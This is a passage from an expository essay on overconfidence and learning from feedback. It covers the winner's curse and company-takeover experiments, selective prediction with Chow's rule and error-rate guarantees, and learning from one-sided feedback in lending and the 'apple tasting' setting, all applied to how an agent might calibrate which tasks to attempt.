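| Overconfident | On each guess | −3.7 | −4.2 | −4.5 |
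| Overconfident | On first guess only | −3.4 | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| Underconfident | On each guess | +2.8 | +1.3 | +1.3 |
| Underconfident | On first guess only | +3.5 | +3.1 | +3.2 |

As the model predicted, overconfident men kept moving away from the truth only when the feedback depended on their latest guess, while underconfident men overshot and then came most of the way back. But most of the overconfident men's error came from misreading the first payoff, and the self-defeating part added less than one unit. The whole effect was about 40% smaller than the model predicted.

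Some of the men began to doubt themselves during the experiment. Among those who started out overconfident, the average overestimate fell from 29 to about 17 percentile points, but almost 80% of them still overrated themselves at the end.

Götte and Kozakiewicz then ran the same task with about 150 other men, whose payoffs depended on a stranger's test rank instead of their own. Men who overrated the stranger finished about 1.1 units closer to the hidden number than men who had overrated themselves. Of those who overrated the stranger, 27% ended up with the right rank, compared with 18% of those who overrated themselves. The pattern reversed for underestimates, where 18% of those who underrated the stranger ended up with the right rank, compared with 30% of those who underrated themselves. The men seem to have been more willing to attribute a surprising result to a mistake about their own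 rank when the result was flattering.

Özyılmaz (2023), in *Mental Models and Endogenous Learning*, gave people far more feedback. In his experiment, 128 participants decided how much to invest in a project of unknown quality over 1,000 periods. Their profit also depended on how they had ranked on an intelligence test. A calculator did the Bayesian reasoning about the project for them, using their own beliefs about their rank. Özyılmaz counted participants as overconfident only if they gave no chance to their true rank or any lower rank, and 42 met this criterion.

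These 42 grew too pessimistic about their projects, as the model predicts. By the last stage, they invested roughly 10 points too little on a scale from 0 to 100. A perfect Bayesian with the same starting beliefs would have invested about 17 points too little.

But Özyılmaz found no sign of the vicious circle. Half of the participants got feedback on their own investments, while the others got feedback on a fixed investment of 100, regardless of what they chose. Overconfident people in the first group should have done worse, but by the end they did not. He suggests that they learned more about their own ability, though the difference in learning between the groups wasn't statistically significant. With only about 20 overconfident people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect. After 1,000 periods, 78% of the overconfident participants still ruled out their true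 rank.

### What a change of environment can correct

An agent's failures may still correct its overconfidence if it has some doubt about its ability and can change its environment. Hestermann and Le Yaouanq study such agents. Their results are easiest to see with the manager from the start of this section, who is unskilled but 90% sure he is skilled.

If a company gives an overconfident manager a new employee every few months, he will eventually learn how skilled he is. He can't plausibly blame a poor record on all of his employees, as he could with just one, because each is as likely to be skilled as not. Over many employees, an unskilled manager succeeds 35% of the time and a skilled one 65%.

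When the manager decides for himself whether to replace an employee, his overconfidence helps correct itself. Suppose he starts with a skilled employee and half of their projects succeed. He expects a 62% success rate with someone new, so he replaces her. This is a mistake, but he eventually gets an unskilled employee, with whom he succeeds only 20% of the time. A success rate that low is very hard to explain if he is skilled. Once he accepts that he is not, he looks for a skilled employee, keeps her, and succeeds half the time, which is the best he can do.

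Hestermann and Le Yaouanq prove that an overconfident agent in such a setting will almost surely end up making the right choice, so its losses are temporary. But it may never learn its exact ability, and can remain somewhat overconfident, because it stops looking for new environments once its self-image is low enough to make staying look best.

In this model, lasting losses come from *under*confidence. Suppose the manager is skilled but only 10% sure of it, and his first employee is unskilled. Half of their projects succeed, and he gives her the credit. He expects only 38% to succeed with anyone else, so he keeps her. He never finds out that he could succeed 80% of the time with a skilled employee.

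Heidhues and colleagues found the opposite, with overconfidence doing the greater harm. The two models agree that an inflated view of one's ability can survive any amount of experience in a single fixed environment. In a disappointing environment, the agent in Heidhues and colleagues' model makes adjustments that cause further disappointment, while the agent in Hestermann and Le Yaouanq's model can leave and gather new evidence. Leaving corrects the agent only if it has some doubt to begin with. An unskilled manager who was completely certain of his skill would keep replacing employees forever.

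The correction also depends on each new environment being independent of the earlier ones. A manager who blames his whole industry, or the kind of people who apply to his company, can use the same excuse for the next employee.

### Inflated starting beliefs or biased updating

Everyone in these models reasons correctly from an inflated starting belief. Real people may also handle good and bad news differently, which affects whether feedback can correct their overconfidence.

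Someone of low ability might be 90% sure that their ability is high, and get a series of reports that are each right 75% of the time. An unbiased learner would need about four reports, typically three bad and one good, to fall to 50%. But if this person gives each bad report only a third as much weight as a good one, three bad reports and one good one cancel out exactly, so their confidence has no tendency to fall, however many reports arrive.

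Grossman and Owens (2011), in *An Unlucky Feeling*, gave people noisy but unbiased feedback on their quiz scores. On average, people overestimated their scores and thought the feedback had been unlucky. They showed no overconfidence when they judged someone else's score. Grossman and Owens attributed the error to inflated starting beliefs rather than biased updating. Like Moore and Healy's quiz taker, someone who expects a high score and sees a low result will sensibly settle on an estimate between the two, and will therefore think the result was too low.

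The feedback improved people's estimates of the score it described, but not their estimates of how they would do next time. They apparently learned that one quiz had gone badly without learning much about their ability. For an agent that faces a new task each time, misjudging its ability is more damaging than misjudging its last score, because its next decision depends on its ability.

Other evidence points to biased updating. In *Managing Self-Confidence*, Mobius, Niederle and colleagues tracked what 656 students believed about their rank on an intelligence test. The students gave more weight to good feedback than to bad. Grossman and Owens suggested that people process information with more bias when they compare themselves with others, as these students did. But in the version of their own study published a year later (Owens and Grossman, 2012), they concluded that both inflated starting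 beliefs and biased processing help overconfidence persist.

Lemoine (2025) shows that even rational Bayesian agents, who update correctly on evidence, misjudge their ability on average. The paper also shows that whether they overestimate or underestimate it depends on how predictable the results of their efforts are.

### Learning more from one's own choices

Choosing a task may itself make people learn unevenly from it. In 2020, Valérian Chambon and colleagues reported four experiments in which people sometimes chose freely between options and sometimes had to take the one they were given. After a free choice, people learned more from good outcomes than from bad ones. After an imposed choice, they showed no such bias. (Language models can show a similar asymmetry.)

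With uneven learning of this kind, an overestimate can persist no matter how often the agent repeats a task. Suppose an agent moves its estimated chance of success 30% of the way toward 100% after each success, but only 10% of the way toward 0% after each failure. If it succeeds half the time, its estimate will hover around 75%, where the upward and downward steps balance. The self-correction through repetition described earlier depends on the agent giving equal weight to its successes and failures.

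Chambon and colleagues' simulations suggested that the bias can help people earn more, perhaps because it makes them stick with a good option after an unlucky result. An agent may therefore choose well while being overconfident about the options it chooses.

### Memories and records that favor success

An agent that updates fairly can still go wrong if its record of past results has changed since the events. David Huffman, Collin Raymond and Julia Shvets studied managers who competed repeatedly for bonuses and learned their ranking each time. Despite this regular, unambiguous feedback, the managers were overconfident about their next ranking, and they remembered their past rankings as better than they had been. Managers with more flattering memories also tended to make more overconfident predictions, though this correlation doesn't prove that the memories caused the predictions.

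Investors can come to overrate their skill without forgetting any losses. They tend to sell shares that have risen and keep those that have fallen. Katrin Gödker, Terrance Odean and Paul Smeets have linked this habit to overconfidence, because investors judge their skill by the gains they chose to realize. Suppose someone buys shares in ten companies, of which five rise and five fall, then sells four of the winners and one of the losers. Four of the five completed trades made money, so they may feel that they pick winners 80% of the time, when the true figure is 50%. The agent selects its evidence twice, first by choosing what to buy and then by choosing which results to count.

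### Wrong models that outlast feedback

People can also fail to learn because they don't think they have anything to learn. Ignacio Esponda, Emanuel Vespa and Sevgi Yuksel studied this with a problem that has nothing to do with ability. Participants judged how likely a project was to be good after seeing the result of a test. Only 15% of projects were good, and the test was right 80% of the time. After a positive test, the chance that a project is good is 41%, because most projects are bad and a fifth of the bad ones also test positive. Many people ignore the 15% and answer 80%.

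After 200 rounds of feedback, participants who knew the two percentages from the start were further from the right answer than those who had to learn from outcomes alone. They had used the percentages to work out an answer they trusted, so they paid less attention to the results. Overconfident agents may ignore their failures for the same reason, and failures are even easier to ignore in bidding games, where a single result is mostly noise.

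## Winner's curse experiments: how much people learn from their own losses

Since the early 1980s, economists have run bidding games in which people decide what to buy, see what it was worth, and often get to try again. These games are the longest-running experimental test of whether people learn from losses they chose to risk.

The *winner's curse* is the tendency of winning bidders to have overestimated the value of what they won. Three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield described it in 1971, after finding that drilling rights in the Gulf of Mexico had earned the industry less than it intended. A tract holds the same oil whoever drills it, but each company relies on its own experts' estimate, and the company with the highest estimate tends to win. This is the optimizer's curse, except that the auction selects the highest estimate. *The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) distinguishes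 a severe form, in which the winner loses money, from a mild one, in which the winner makes less than expected. To avoid both, a bidder has to estimate the tract's value on the assumption that everyone else's estimate was lower.

Max Bazerman and William Samuelson demonstrated the severe form of the winner's curse, in which the winner loses money, in 1983. They held 48 auctions among MBA students at Boston University, selling jars of coins and similar objects worth $8 each. The students' estimates of the value averaged only $5.13, which should have protected them from overbidding. But the average winning bid was $10.01, so winners lost about $2 on average. The students got no feedback until all the auctions were over, so the experiment couldn't test whether they would learn to avoid the curse.

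The basic effect is easy to reproduce. In *The Winner's Curse*, an updated collection of Thaler's columns on economic anomalies, Thaler and Imas (2025) report that they repeated the main experiments behind the book online and got the same results. Imas also had his students replicate classic studies in class for nearly a decade, and none failed. However, a demonstration that fits into one class is weak evidence of what people would learn over many rounds.

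### The company task

Samuelson and Bazerman designed a second game that is better suited to studying learning because it has only one bidder. A company is worth between $0 and $100 a share to its owner, with every value equally likely, and 50% more than that to the buyer. Only the owner knows the value. The buyer makes one offer, and the owner accepts if it is at least what the company is worth to them.

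Most people reason that the company is worth $50 to the owner on average, and therefore $75 to the buyer, so an offer between the two should benefit both sides. In Samuelson and Bazerman's experiment, over 90% of participants made an offer, and most offered between $50 and $75. The results were similar when participants played for real money.

The mistake is to forget that the owner will sell only if the company is worth no more than the offer. The owner will accept $60, for example, only if the company is worth $60 or less.

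| Value to the owner | Chance | Result for the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| $0 to $40 | 40% | Deal, with a loss of up to $60 |
| $40 to $60 | 20% | Deal, with a gain of up to $30 |
| $60 to $100 | 40% | No deal |

An offer of $60 buys companies worth an average of $30 to their owners and $45 to the buyer, who loses an average of $15 per deal. In general, an offer of *B* buys companies worth an average of *B*/2 to their owners and 3*B*/4 to the buyer, for an average loss of *B*/4, so the best offer is zero.

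The buyer learns little from a single result, because a third of these deals make money. At $60, the profit or loss on a deal has a standard deviation of about $26. The buyer would need about 12 deals, which takes about 20 offers, before the average loss was two standard errors from zero. Finding a better price by trial and error would take far longer. An offer of $50 loses $6.25 on average, counting offers that the owner rejects, while an offer of $60 loses $9. The buyer would have to make nearly 400 offers at each price to detect this difference by the same standard.

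Rejected offers can also mislead. If the owner turns down $60, the company was worth more than that to the owner, and at least $90 to the buyer. A buyer who learns this will see that a higher offer would have made money. But a higher offer also means paying more for every less valuable company. Charness and Levin (2007) work this out in *The Origin of the Winner's Curse* for companies worth a whole number of dollars. Raising an offer from $59 to $60 wins one extra company, the one worth $60, and gains $30 on it, but it also costs an extra $1 on each of the 60 companies worth $0 to $59.

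A bidder who offers zero never gains or loses anything, so no result confirms that the offer was right. In a real takeover, the bidder probably wouldn't learn the company's value either. But in the main learning experiments, participants saw that value after every round, even without a deal. They had nearly full feedback, so any failure to learn was not due to missing outcomes.

### Five learners out of 69

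*An evaluation of learning in the bilateral winner's curse* (Ball, Bazerman and Carroll, 1991) studied whether people improve at this task with practice. Thaler describes an early version of the work, in which 69 MBA students at Northwestern University played 20 rounds for money. After each round, they saw the company's value, whether their offer had succeeded, and how much they had gained or lost. Only five students (7%) learned to offer $1 or less, starting in round 8 on average. The others showed no sign of learning, and the average offer rose slightly in the last few rounds.

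Twenty rounds is not many, since a student who offered $60 each time would have made only about 12 deals. But participants' understanding also failed to improve when researchers tried to help by having them compare versions of the task with different numbers, showing them their full history of offers and results, or replacing the computer with a human seller.

Bereby-Meyer and Grosskopf (2008), in *Overcoming the winner's curse*, argue that people fail because they adjust to their latest results, which depend only partly on the quality of their decisions. When the researchers reduced the variation in the feedback, people did significantly better.

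To see why this might work, suppose a buyer makes the same $60 offer for ten companies at once and sees only the average result. A single offer loses money 40% of the time, but the average of ten would show a loss about 91% of the time. A buyer who avoids whatever went badly last time would then usually change their offer in the right direction. The same should apply to an agent that reviews its tasks in batches instead of reacting to each one.

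### The same mistake without a seller

One explanation for the winner's curse is that people don't think carefully enough about what other people know. Charness and Levin tested this explanation with a version of the company task that had no seller. Each participant saw 100 cards on a screen, numbered from 0 to 99. The computer turned the cards over and shuffled them, and the participant named a bid and picked a card. If the bid was at least as high as the card's value, the participant paid the bid and received 1.5 times that value. Otherwise nothing happened.

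People still bid too much. Across versions, the average bid ranged from 29 to 39, and the share of zero bids from 8% to 40%. Neither changed much over 30 rounds, although people did respond to their results.

| Result of previous round | Raised bid | Kept bid | Lowered bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | 27% | 39% | 34% |
| Loss | 20% | 26% | 55% |
| No deal | 30% | 56% | 14% |

Losses were twice as common as gains, as expected from the arithmetic, and people tended to lower their bids after a loss. But rounds without a deal were even more common, and after those rounds, people were twice as likely to raise their bids as to lower them. Charness and Levin suggest that people may have wanted something to happen. Overall, people raised their bids about as often as they lowered them.

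To test whether people avoid bidding zero because it is boring, Charness and Levin ran a version with cards from 20 to 119, where the best bid is 40 and makes a small profit on average. More than 80% of bids were still too high. However, participants had little reason to correct these mistakes, since a bid of 60 breaks even and the best bid earns only about one point per round.

In a simpler version, half the cards were worth 0 and half were worth 99. The only sensible bids were 0, which was safe, and 99, which was equally likely to gain 49.5 or lose 99. Most people saw that bids in between made no sense, but only 30% to 59% of bids were zero. When Charness and Levin offered the same options to 46 other people as lotteries with stated odds, 39 chose the safe one. So most people can recognize that this gamble is bad when someone spells it out. They have trouble working out what it would mean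 for their bid to succeed, which Charness and Levin call contingent reasoning.

Two kinds of help worked better than the wins and losses from 30 rounds of play. Longer instructions with more examples raised the share of zero bids in the 100-card game by 18 to 19 percentage points, and playing the two-value version first raised it by 13 to 15.

### Repeated auctions

Auctions give people more to learn from because they can also watch their rivals. Thaler describes experiments by John Kagel and colleagues in which each bidder received a private estimate of an object's value, accurate to within a known margin. After each auction, the researchers posted all the bids and applied the profit or loss to the winner's balance, which usually started at about $10.

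In groups of three to five, bidders made a profit, though only about 65% of what theory predicts for skilled bidders. They typically then moved to groups of six or seven, where they lost an average of $0.88 per auction instead of making the predicted $4.68. With more rivals, the highest estimate is likely to be further above the item's true value, so bidders should become more cautious. These bidders instead became more aggressive, which suggests they had not learned in the small groups why they should hold back.

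In a group of six, a bidder wins one auction in six on average, so most of the available lessons come from other people's purchases. *Learning in common value auctions* (Garvin and Kagel, 1994) considers how bidders learn in repeated auctions, both from their own results and by observing others. An agent working alone can learn only from its own results, unless it can read other agents' records.

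People can learn to avoid the winner's curse with enough experience, but what they learn may not transfer to new settings. Charness and Levin cite evidence that extremely experienced bidders avoid it in the laboratory, and that professionals avoid it in familiar roles but often not in unfamiliar ones. Thaler describes an experiment in which managers of construction firms, who regularly bid for contracts, did no better than students. The researchers concluded that the managers relied on rules of thumb from their industry without understanding why the rules worked there.

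Experience does not guarantee good results in real markets either. Ken Hendricks, Robert Porter and Bryan Boudreau examined 18 companies and consortia that bid for oil and gas leases in the Gulf of Mexico between 1954 and 1969, making an average of 225 bids each. Twelve of them would have earned more if they had lowered all their bids by some fixed percentage. For the median bidder, the best reduction was about a third. Many of the bids came before anyone knew how earlier wells would turn out, so the companies had less feedback than one would expect from so many bids. *Acquisition experience and the winner's curse in corporate acquisitions* (Arroyabe and Hussinger, 2023) found that experience of earlier acquisitions did not prevent buyers from overpaying.

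### Learning or leaving

A group of bidders can do better on average even if none of them learns anything. Suppose 60 of 100 bidders lose an average of $3 per auction and the other 40 gain $1. The group's average loss is $1.40. If 45 of the losing bidders go bankrupt or give up, and everyone else gets the same results as before, the average loss falls to 9 cents. Someone who looked only at the averages might conclude that experience had nearly eliminated the winner's curse.

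In auction experiments, bidders who run out of money have to stop. Casari, Ham and Kagel (2007), in *Selection bias, demographic effects and ability effects in common value auctions experiments*, found that these bankruptcies caused strong selection effects. People who had earned less were also less likely to come back for later sessions as experienced bidders. Ignoring these selection effects gave misleading estimates of learning. The researchers could detect the problem only by varying the experimental conditions, not with standard statistical corrections. Bidders with lower college admission test scores were among the most prone to the curse at the start, as were economics and business students.

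The company task gives a cleaner test of learning because everyone plays every round. Charness and Levin also paid participants for only a few randomly chosen rounds, which helped prevent bankruptcies. Participants improved little when nobody could leave.

A single bidder can also leave without learning. Someone who quits after losing $10 may still think their bids were sensible and their luck was bad. Quitting prevents further losses, but it also stops the results that might change their mind, as in the hot stove effect. Even in the company task, a student who offers zero may have understood the problem or may have given up. An experimenter could distinguish the two by making the company worth 2.5 times as much to the buyer as to the owner. An offer of *B* would then gain *B*/4 per deal on average, and the best offer would be $100. A student who had understood the problem would start bidding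 again, while one who had given up might not.

### Staying out for lack of confidence

People may also stay out of a market from the start because they doubt their own judgement. If those who are wrong tend to know it, this would keep many errors out of the market without anyone having to learn from losses.

*Confidence, Self-Selection, and Bias in the Aggregate* (Enke, Graeber and Oprea, 2023) tested this on 15 problems that people often get wrong, including a version of the company task. The 2,153 online participants first solved each problem. Most then joined groups of ten, in which they bet on their answer, bid for a bonus that depended on the answer being right, or chose how many votes to give it in a committee. Others only stated how confident they were.

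Suppose four people in a group of ten have the right answer. If everyone bets the same amount, 40% of the points back it. If the four bet 75 points each and the others bet 50, the share rises to 50%. If everyone then becomes more overconfident and bets 20 points more, the share falls only slightly, to 47.5%. The difference in confidence between people who are right and people who are wrong matters most. This is discrimination again, but between people instead of between one agent's tasks.

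Participants were overconfident on all 15 problems, but self-selection still improved results on average because they were more confident in correct answers (76% on average) than in incorrect ones (64%). The benefit was large for problems about compound interest and those that required several steps of reasoning, where people who got the answer wrong were less confident, but close to zero for several others. A panel of 38 researchers, mostly specialists in behavioral or experimental economics, overestimated both how well confidence tracks performance and how much self-selection would help.

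In the company task, self-selection made the results slightly worse. People with the right answer bet a little less on it than others bet on their wrong answers, and the five highest bidders in each group of ten were less likely to be right than five people picked at random. Those who overbid apparently had little idea they were wrong, so doubt would not have kept them out. But participants did each problem only once, so the study can't show whether losses would have made the overbidders less confident.

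### Choosing tasks without rivals

Some of the overbidding in auctions seems to come from competition itself, so it shouldn't affect an agent that chooses tasks alone. Ngangoué and Schotter (2022), in *The Common-Probability Auction Puzzle*, had groups of four students bid for lottery tickets. In one version, bidders knew the chance of winning a prize but were unsure of its size, and in the other it was the reverse. The two versions were mathematically equivalent, but people overbid substantially when the size was uncertain and tended to bid slightly less than theory predicts when the chance was uncertain.

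In further experiments, people who valued the tickets outside an auction were close to the correct value in both versions. When they had to compete, they overestimated the value of the tickets with uncertain prizes. This is encouraging for an agent that works alone and estimates its chance of earning a known reward, because it faces neither competition nor an uncertain prize.

The card game shows that the mistake in the company task doesn't depend on having rivals. It can affect any agent when someone else decides which tasks it gets. Suppose a freelance programmer offers to fix any bug for $600. Clients know what each bug would cost them to fix in-house, and they hire her only if that is more than $600. The in-house costs are spread evenly between $0 and $1,000, and her own cost for each bug is 80% of the client's. The average bug would cost her $400, so she expects to make $200 per job.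 But the bugs she is hired to fix would cost clients $800 on average, so they cost her $640 on average and she loses $40 per job.

She is right about her own speed and about the average bug, but wrong about which bugs clients will send her, and more practice at fixing them won't reveal that mistake. She still makes money on about 38% of the jobs, because any bug that would cost a client between $600 and $750 costs her less than her fee. If she looks only at her total losses, she may decide that she is slow, when she should have charged more.

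## Learning when to decline if declined tasks give no outcome

An agent with imperfect judgement can still keep its failure rate low by turning down the tasks it is least sure of. Machine-learning researchers call this *selective prediction*. They usually assume that someone can check a fair sample of all tasks, including those the system would turn down. An agent that picks its own tasks has no such sample, which limits what it can learn about how sure it should be before accepting one.

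### Coverage, risk and Chow's rule

Two numbers describe how a selective system performs. *Coverage* is the share of offered tasks that it attempts, and *selective risk* is its error rate on those tasks. Let *g* be 1 for an attempted task and 0 for a declined one, and let *ℓ* be 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. Then

coverage = average of *g*,

selective risk = average of (*ℓ* × *g*) / coverage.

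Agent C, from the ten-task table at the start, attempts five of its ten tasks and fails one of those five, so its coverage is 50% and its selective risk is 20%. If it attempted all ten, its selective risk would be 50%. Agent B, which discriminates perfectly, would have 50% coverage and no failures with a threshold of 85%.

Discrimination makes a large difference in practice. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) compared two measures of a network's confidence on ImageNet, a collection of photographs to classify. The first was the network's highest output, and the second was how much its output varied when they switched off random parts of it. At 60% coverage, the error rate was 10% with the first measure and more than 20% with the second.

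Chow's rule, from 1970, gives the threshold for answering if the probabilities are correct. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right answer, and *c* for declining. An answer with a probability *p* of being right has an average penalty of 1 − *p*, so the system should answer only if *p* is above 1 − *c*. If the penalty for declining is 0.2, for example, the threshold is 80%. This matches the break-even threshold described earlier, because compared with declining, a right answer gains *c* and a wrong one loses 1 − *c*.

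*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the system doesn't need exact probabilities, since an error changes its decision only if it moves the estimate across the threshold. But *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites earlier work showing that Chow's rule does poorly when the probability estimates are significantly wrong.

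### Guaranteeing an error rate

It can be hard to quantify how bad a mistake is. Geifman and El-Yaniv give the example of a self-driving car that has to decide when to hand control to a human. Their method instead lets the user set the highest acceptable error rate, then looks for the threshold that gives the most coverage without exceeding that rate.

1. Collect a random sample of tasks with known outcomes, and record the system's confidence in each.
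2. Pick a candidate threshold and count the failures among the tasks above it.
3. Work out the highest true error rate that is still plausible given that count.
4. If this is below the target, try a lower threshold. If not, try a higher one.

The third step allows for luck. A system with no failures in 59 tasks could still have a true error rate of almost 5%, since a system with that error rate would complete 59 tasks without a failure about one time in 20. The method also uses a stricter standard of plausibility when it tries more thresholds. Otherwise it might choose one that passed by luck, which would be another case of the optimizer's curse.

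Geifman and El-Yaniv tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories. Their network classified about 94% of images correctly. They used roughly 5,000 images to set the threshold and another 5,000 to check it. When they asked for an error rate of at most 1%, with 99.9% certainty, the system answered on 79% of the new images, and 0.9% of those answers were wrong.

Researchers now do much the same for language models. The method in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) takes any measure of a model's uncertainty, computes an upper bound on the error rate at each threshold, and picks the most permissive threshold that meets the target. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) also chooses a threshold from calibration data. Its guarantees assume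 that the data are independent draws from one distribution, or at least exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information.

An agent's own record doesn't meet this condition. If the agent has attempted only tasks that it rated at 80% or more, it can use its record to check whether a threshold of 80% or 90% meets the target, but not whether 70% would, because the record contains no outcomes for tasks rated between 70% and 80%.

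### What attempted tasks can show

Even without outcomes for declined tasks, an agent can learn how well calibrated it is on the tasks it attempts. Suppose it writes down its confidence in every task and attempts all those at 60% or above. At each of these levels it has attempted every task it was offered, so nothing is missing from the record. In symbols,

P(success | confidence *c*, attempted) = P(success | confidence *c*).

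This holds whenever acceptance depends only on the recorded confidence. The table shows a possible record for an agent offered 100 tasks at each confidence level.

| Recorded confidence | Attempted | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 75 |
| 80% | 100 | 64 |
| 70% | 100 | 55 |
| 60% | 100 | 45 |
| 50% | 0 | unknown |
| 40% | 0 | unknown |

The agent's confidence averages 75% on the tasks it attempted, but only 60% of them succeeded. It can correct this by replacing each confidence level with the success rate it observed there, so that a task it would once have put at 80% now gets 64%. With even stakes, it should also stop attempting tasks that it originally put at 60%. It gained 78 points in all, and would have gained 88 without those tasks. (A success rate of 45% in 100 attempts is only one standard error below 50%, so it would need about 400 attempts at that level to be reasonably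 sure.)

The agent that needed to halve its estimates could also have learned this from accepted tasks alone, if it had kept its original estimates and looked at more than its average disappointment.

### Three ways this goes wrong

The agent may choose tasks using impressions that it doesn't record. Suppose half of the tasks to which it gives a 60% chance of success feel right and succeed 80% of the time, while the other half feel wrong and succeed 30% of the time. If it attempts only the ones that feel right, its record will show an 80% success rate for tasks rated at 60%. This is correct for tasks that it selects in the same way, but the rate for all tasks with that rating is 55%. Anyone who attempted all of them based on the record would be overconfident by 25 points.

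This is the usual difficulty with selective labels in courts and banks. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, a model trained on observed outcomes estimates how likely an outcome is among people whom a human decision-maker had already judged a certain way, not how likely it is for any given person. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) notes that judges probably rely on private information when they release defendants, as do borrowers when they decide whether to accept a loan's terms. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that selection in bail cases involves two people, since the judge sets an amount and the defendant either pays it or stays in jail.

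One response is to give a range for the success rate instead of a single figure. If the agent attempted 50 of 100 tasks and succeeded at 40, its success rate for all 100 is between 40% and 90%. The 2022 paper develops ways to estimate such ranges from data and narrow them with further assumptions.

Another approach, used in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023), is to compare decision-makers. Suppose a court randomly assigns similar defendants to two judges, 100 to each. The strict judge releases 50, of whom 5 fail to appear in court, and the lenient judge releases 80, of whom 14 fail to appear. If the lenient judge would release everyone the strict judge would, the 30 extra people account for 9 of the 14 failures, a rate of 30%. The comparison provides no information about the 20 defendants whom both judges would detain.

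The agent may also extrapolate below its threshold. In the table, success rates are about 15 points below confidence at every level, so the agent might guess that it would succeed at 35% of the tasks it gives a 50% chance. But perhaps it gives 50% to anything unfamiliar and would succeed at 65% of those tasks. *Adaptive Data Debiasing through Bounded Exploration* (2021) proves that a decision-maker who learns only from cases above the threshold overestimates the underlying distributions. For example, a bank that lends only to people with high credit scores will overestimate the typical score of people who repay, because it never sees the low scorers who would have repaid.

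Finally, the agent's ability may change. If it gets worse, new failures will show this, although old successes may hide it for a while. An improvement is harder to detect. Suppose the agent stopped attempting tasks it gave a 60% chance of success because only 45% of them succeeded, and then an upgrade raises that rate to 65%. Better results on the tasks it still attempts will give it good reason to suspect that it has also improved at the ones it declines, but it will have no direct evidence of that.

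### Why the threshold can rise but not fall

An agent that attempts every task above its threshold and declines the rest can learn that the threshold is too low, but not that it is too high. If tasks just above the threshold keep failing, the agent has reason to raise it. But the agent has no outcomes from tasks below the threshold to show whether it should lower it.

*Individually Fair Learning with One-Sided Feedback* (2022) distinguishes this from an ordinary bandit problem, where the player sees only the result of the chosen action. Here, an agent that accepts a task learns what accepting was worth and whether declining would have been better, but it learns neither if it declines.

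Bad luck can therefore permanently raise the agent's threshold for attempting tasks. Suppose tasks the agent rates at 60% succeed 55% of the time, so they are worth attempting at even stakes. If the agent drops them whenever fewer than half of its first 20 attempts succeed, it will drop them by mistake about 25% of the time. This is the hot stove effect again, but here a single unlucky run makes the agent give up a whole class of tasks. The agent can still lower its threshold on a hunch, or by assuming that success rates change gradually from one confidence level to the next, but it has to attempt some of the dropped tasks to test whether it was right.

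### How much one-sided feedback costs in theory

Long, Helmbold and Littlestone (2000), in *Apple tasting*, studied how a learner can cope when it gets feedback only on what it accepts. They started with a learner that gets full feedback and makes a limited number of mistakes, at most *M*₊ bad apples eaten and *M*₋ good apples rejected. They showed how to turn it into one that needs feedback only on the apples it eats. According to Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, the expected number of mistakes over *T* apples is then at most

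*M*₊ + 2√(*T* × *M*₋).

The second term arises because the learner doesn't see what happens to rejected apples. One way to derive it is to have the learner eat, with a small probability *q*, each apple it would otherwise reject. This adds at most about *qT* bad apples. Discovering each mistaken rejection takes an average of 1/*q* good apples, so the learner may lose *M*₋/*q* good apples. The sum of these two losses is smallest when *q* = √(*M*₋/*T*), where it equals the second term.

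Suppose *M*₊ is 5, *M*₋ is 1 and there are 10,000 apples. With full feedback, the learner makes at most 6 mistakes. With one-sided feedback, it should eat 1% of the apples it would otherwise reject, and can expect at most 205 mistakes. With a million apples, that limit rises to 2,005, about ten times as many, but falls from about 2% of the apples to 0.2%.

How hard a problem is depends heavily on which kind of mistake the learner has to discover. At the stall described earlier, at most one variety of apple was good, and a shopper who rejected everything would never have found it. If instead all varieties but one are good, the shopper can eat everything until they find a bad apple, then avoid that variety. They need only one mistake to learn which variety is bad, even without feedback on rejected apples.

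Raman and colleagues show that when some rule in a known class fits every outcome, the best achievable number of mistakes either stays constant, grows with the square root of *T*, or grows in proportion to *T*. With full feedback, the square-root case does not occur. Devale and colleagues find that when learners choose the order of their tasks, mistakes can also grow without limit but no faster than the logarithm of the number of tasks. Picking the most informative task next can therefore help a great deal, though not in every problem.

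*Deterministic Apple Tasting* (Chase and Mehalel, 2024) proves that any class of rules learnable in this setting can also be learned without randomness. But these results depend on rules that connect one task to another. If nothing about the accepted tasks carries over to a declined one, the learner can find out about that task only by trying it.

### Lending with optimistic labels

A bank faces the same problem with loans, because it only finds out whether a customer repays if it lends the money. *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story* (2020) shows that a model trained in the usual way on accepted cases can keep reinforcing its own past misjudgements.

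*Neural Pseudo-Label Optimism for the Bank Loan Problem* (Pacchiano, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes a solution for neural networks. When an applicant arrives, the bank adds them to its data as if they had repaid, and retrains the model. If the retrained model predicts repayment, the bank makes the loan. The invented result, or *pseudo-label*, changes the decision only when the bank has little evidence about similar people.

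A bank might simply count past results and lend if at least half were repayments. For the first applicant of a new kind, it has only the invented repayment, so it lends. If that loan fails, the record is one real default and one invented repayment, so the bank lends to the next such applicant too. After a second default, defaults outnumber repayments and it stops. The bank can thus correct its model after wrongly accepting applicants, which it could never do after wrongly rejecting them.

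Pacchiano and colleagues found that among applicants whom the current model would reject, their method was three to five times more likely to accept those who deserved a loan than those who didn't. On three benchmarks, it matched or beat other methods, including one that accepted some cases at random. They also proved that its losses grow only logarithmically under certain conditions, such as a clear separation between applicants worth accepting and the rest.

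Those conditions matter because a few unlucky results can outweigh an optimistic label. If 60% of a group would repay, the first two loans will both fail 16% of the time, and the bank that counts results will then stop lending to the whole group. Optimism also doesn't always help. Pacchiano and colleagues cite a study of spam filtering in which a simple greedy strategy did better than the original apple-tasting method. As with the bandit algorithms described earlier, the optimistic prediction is used to make choices and shouldn't be read as the bank's real confidence.

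### Attempting declined tasks at random

The most direct remedy is for the agent to attempt a few declined tasks, chosen at random. Random selection also prevents the agent's unrecorded impressions from affecting which of these declined tasks it attempts.

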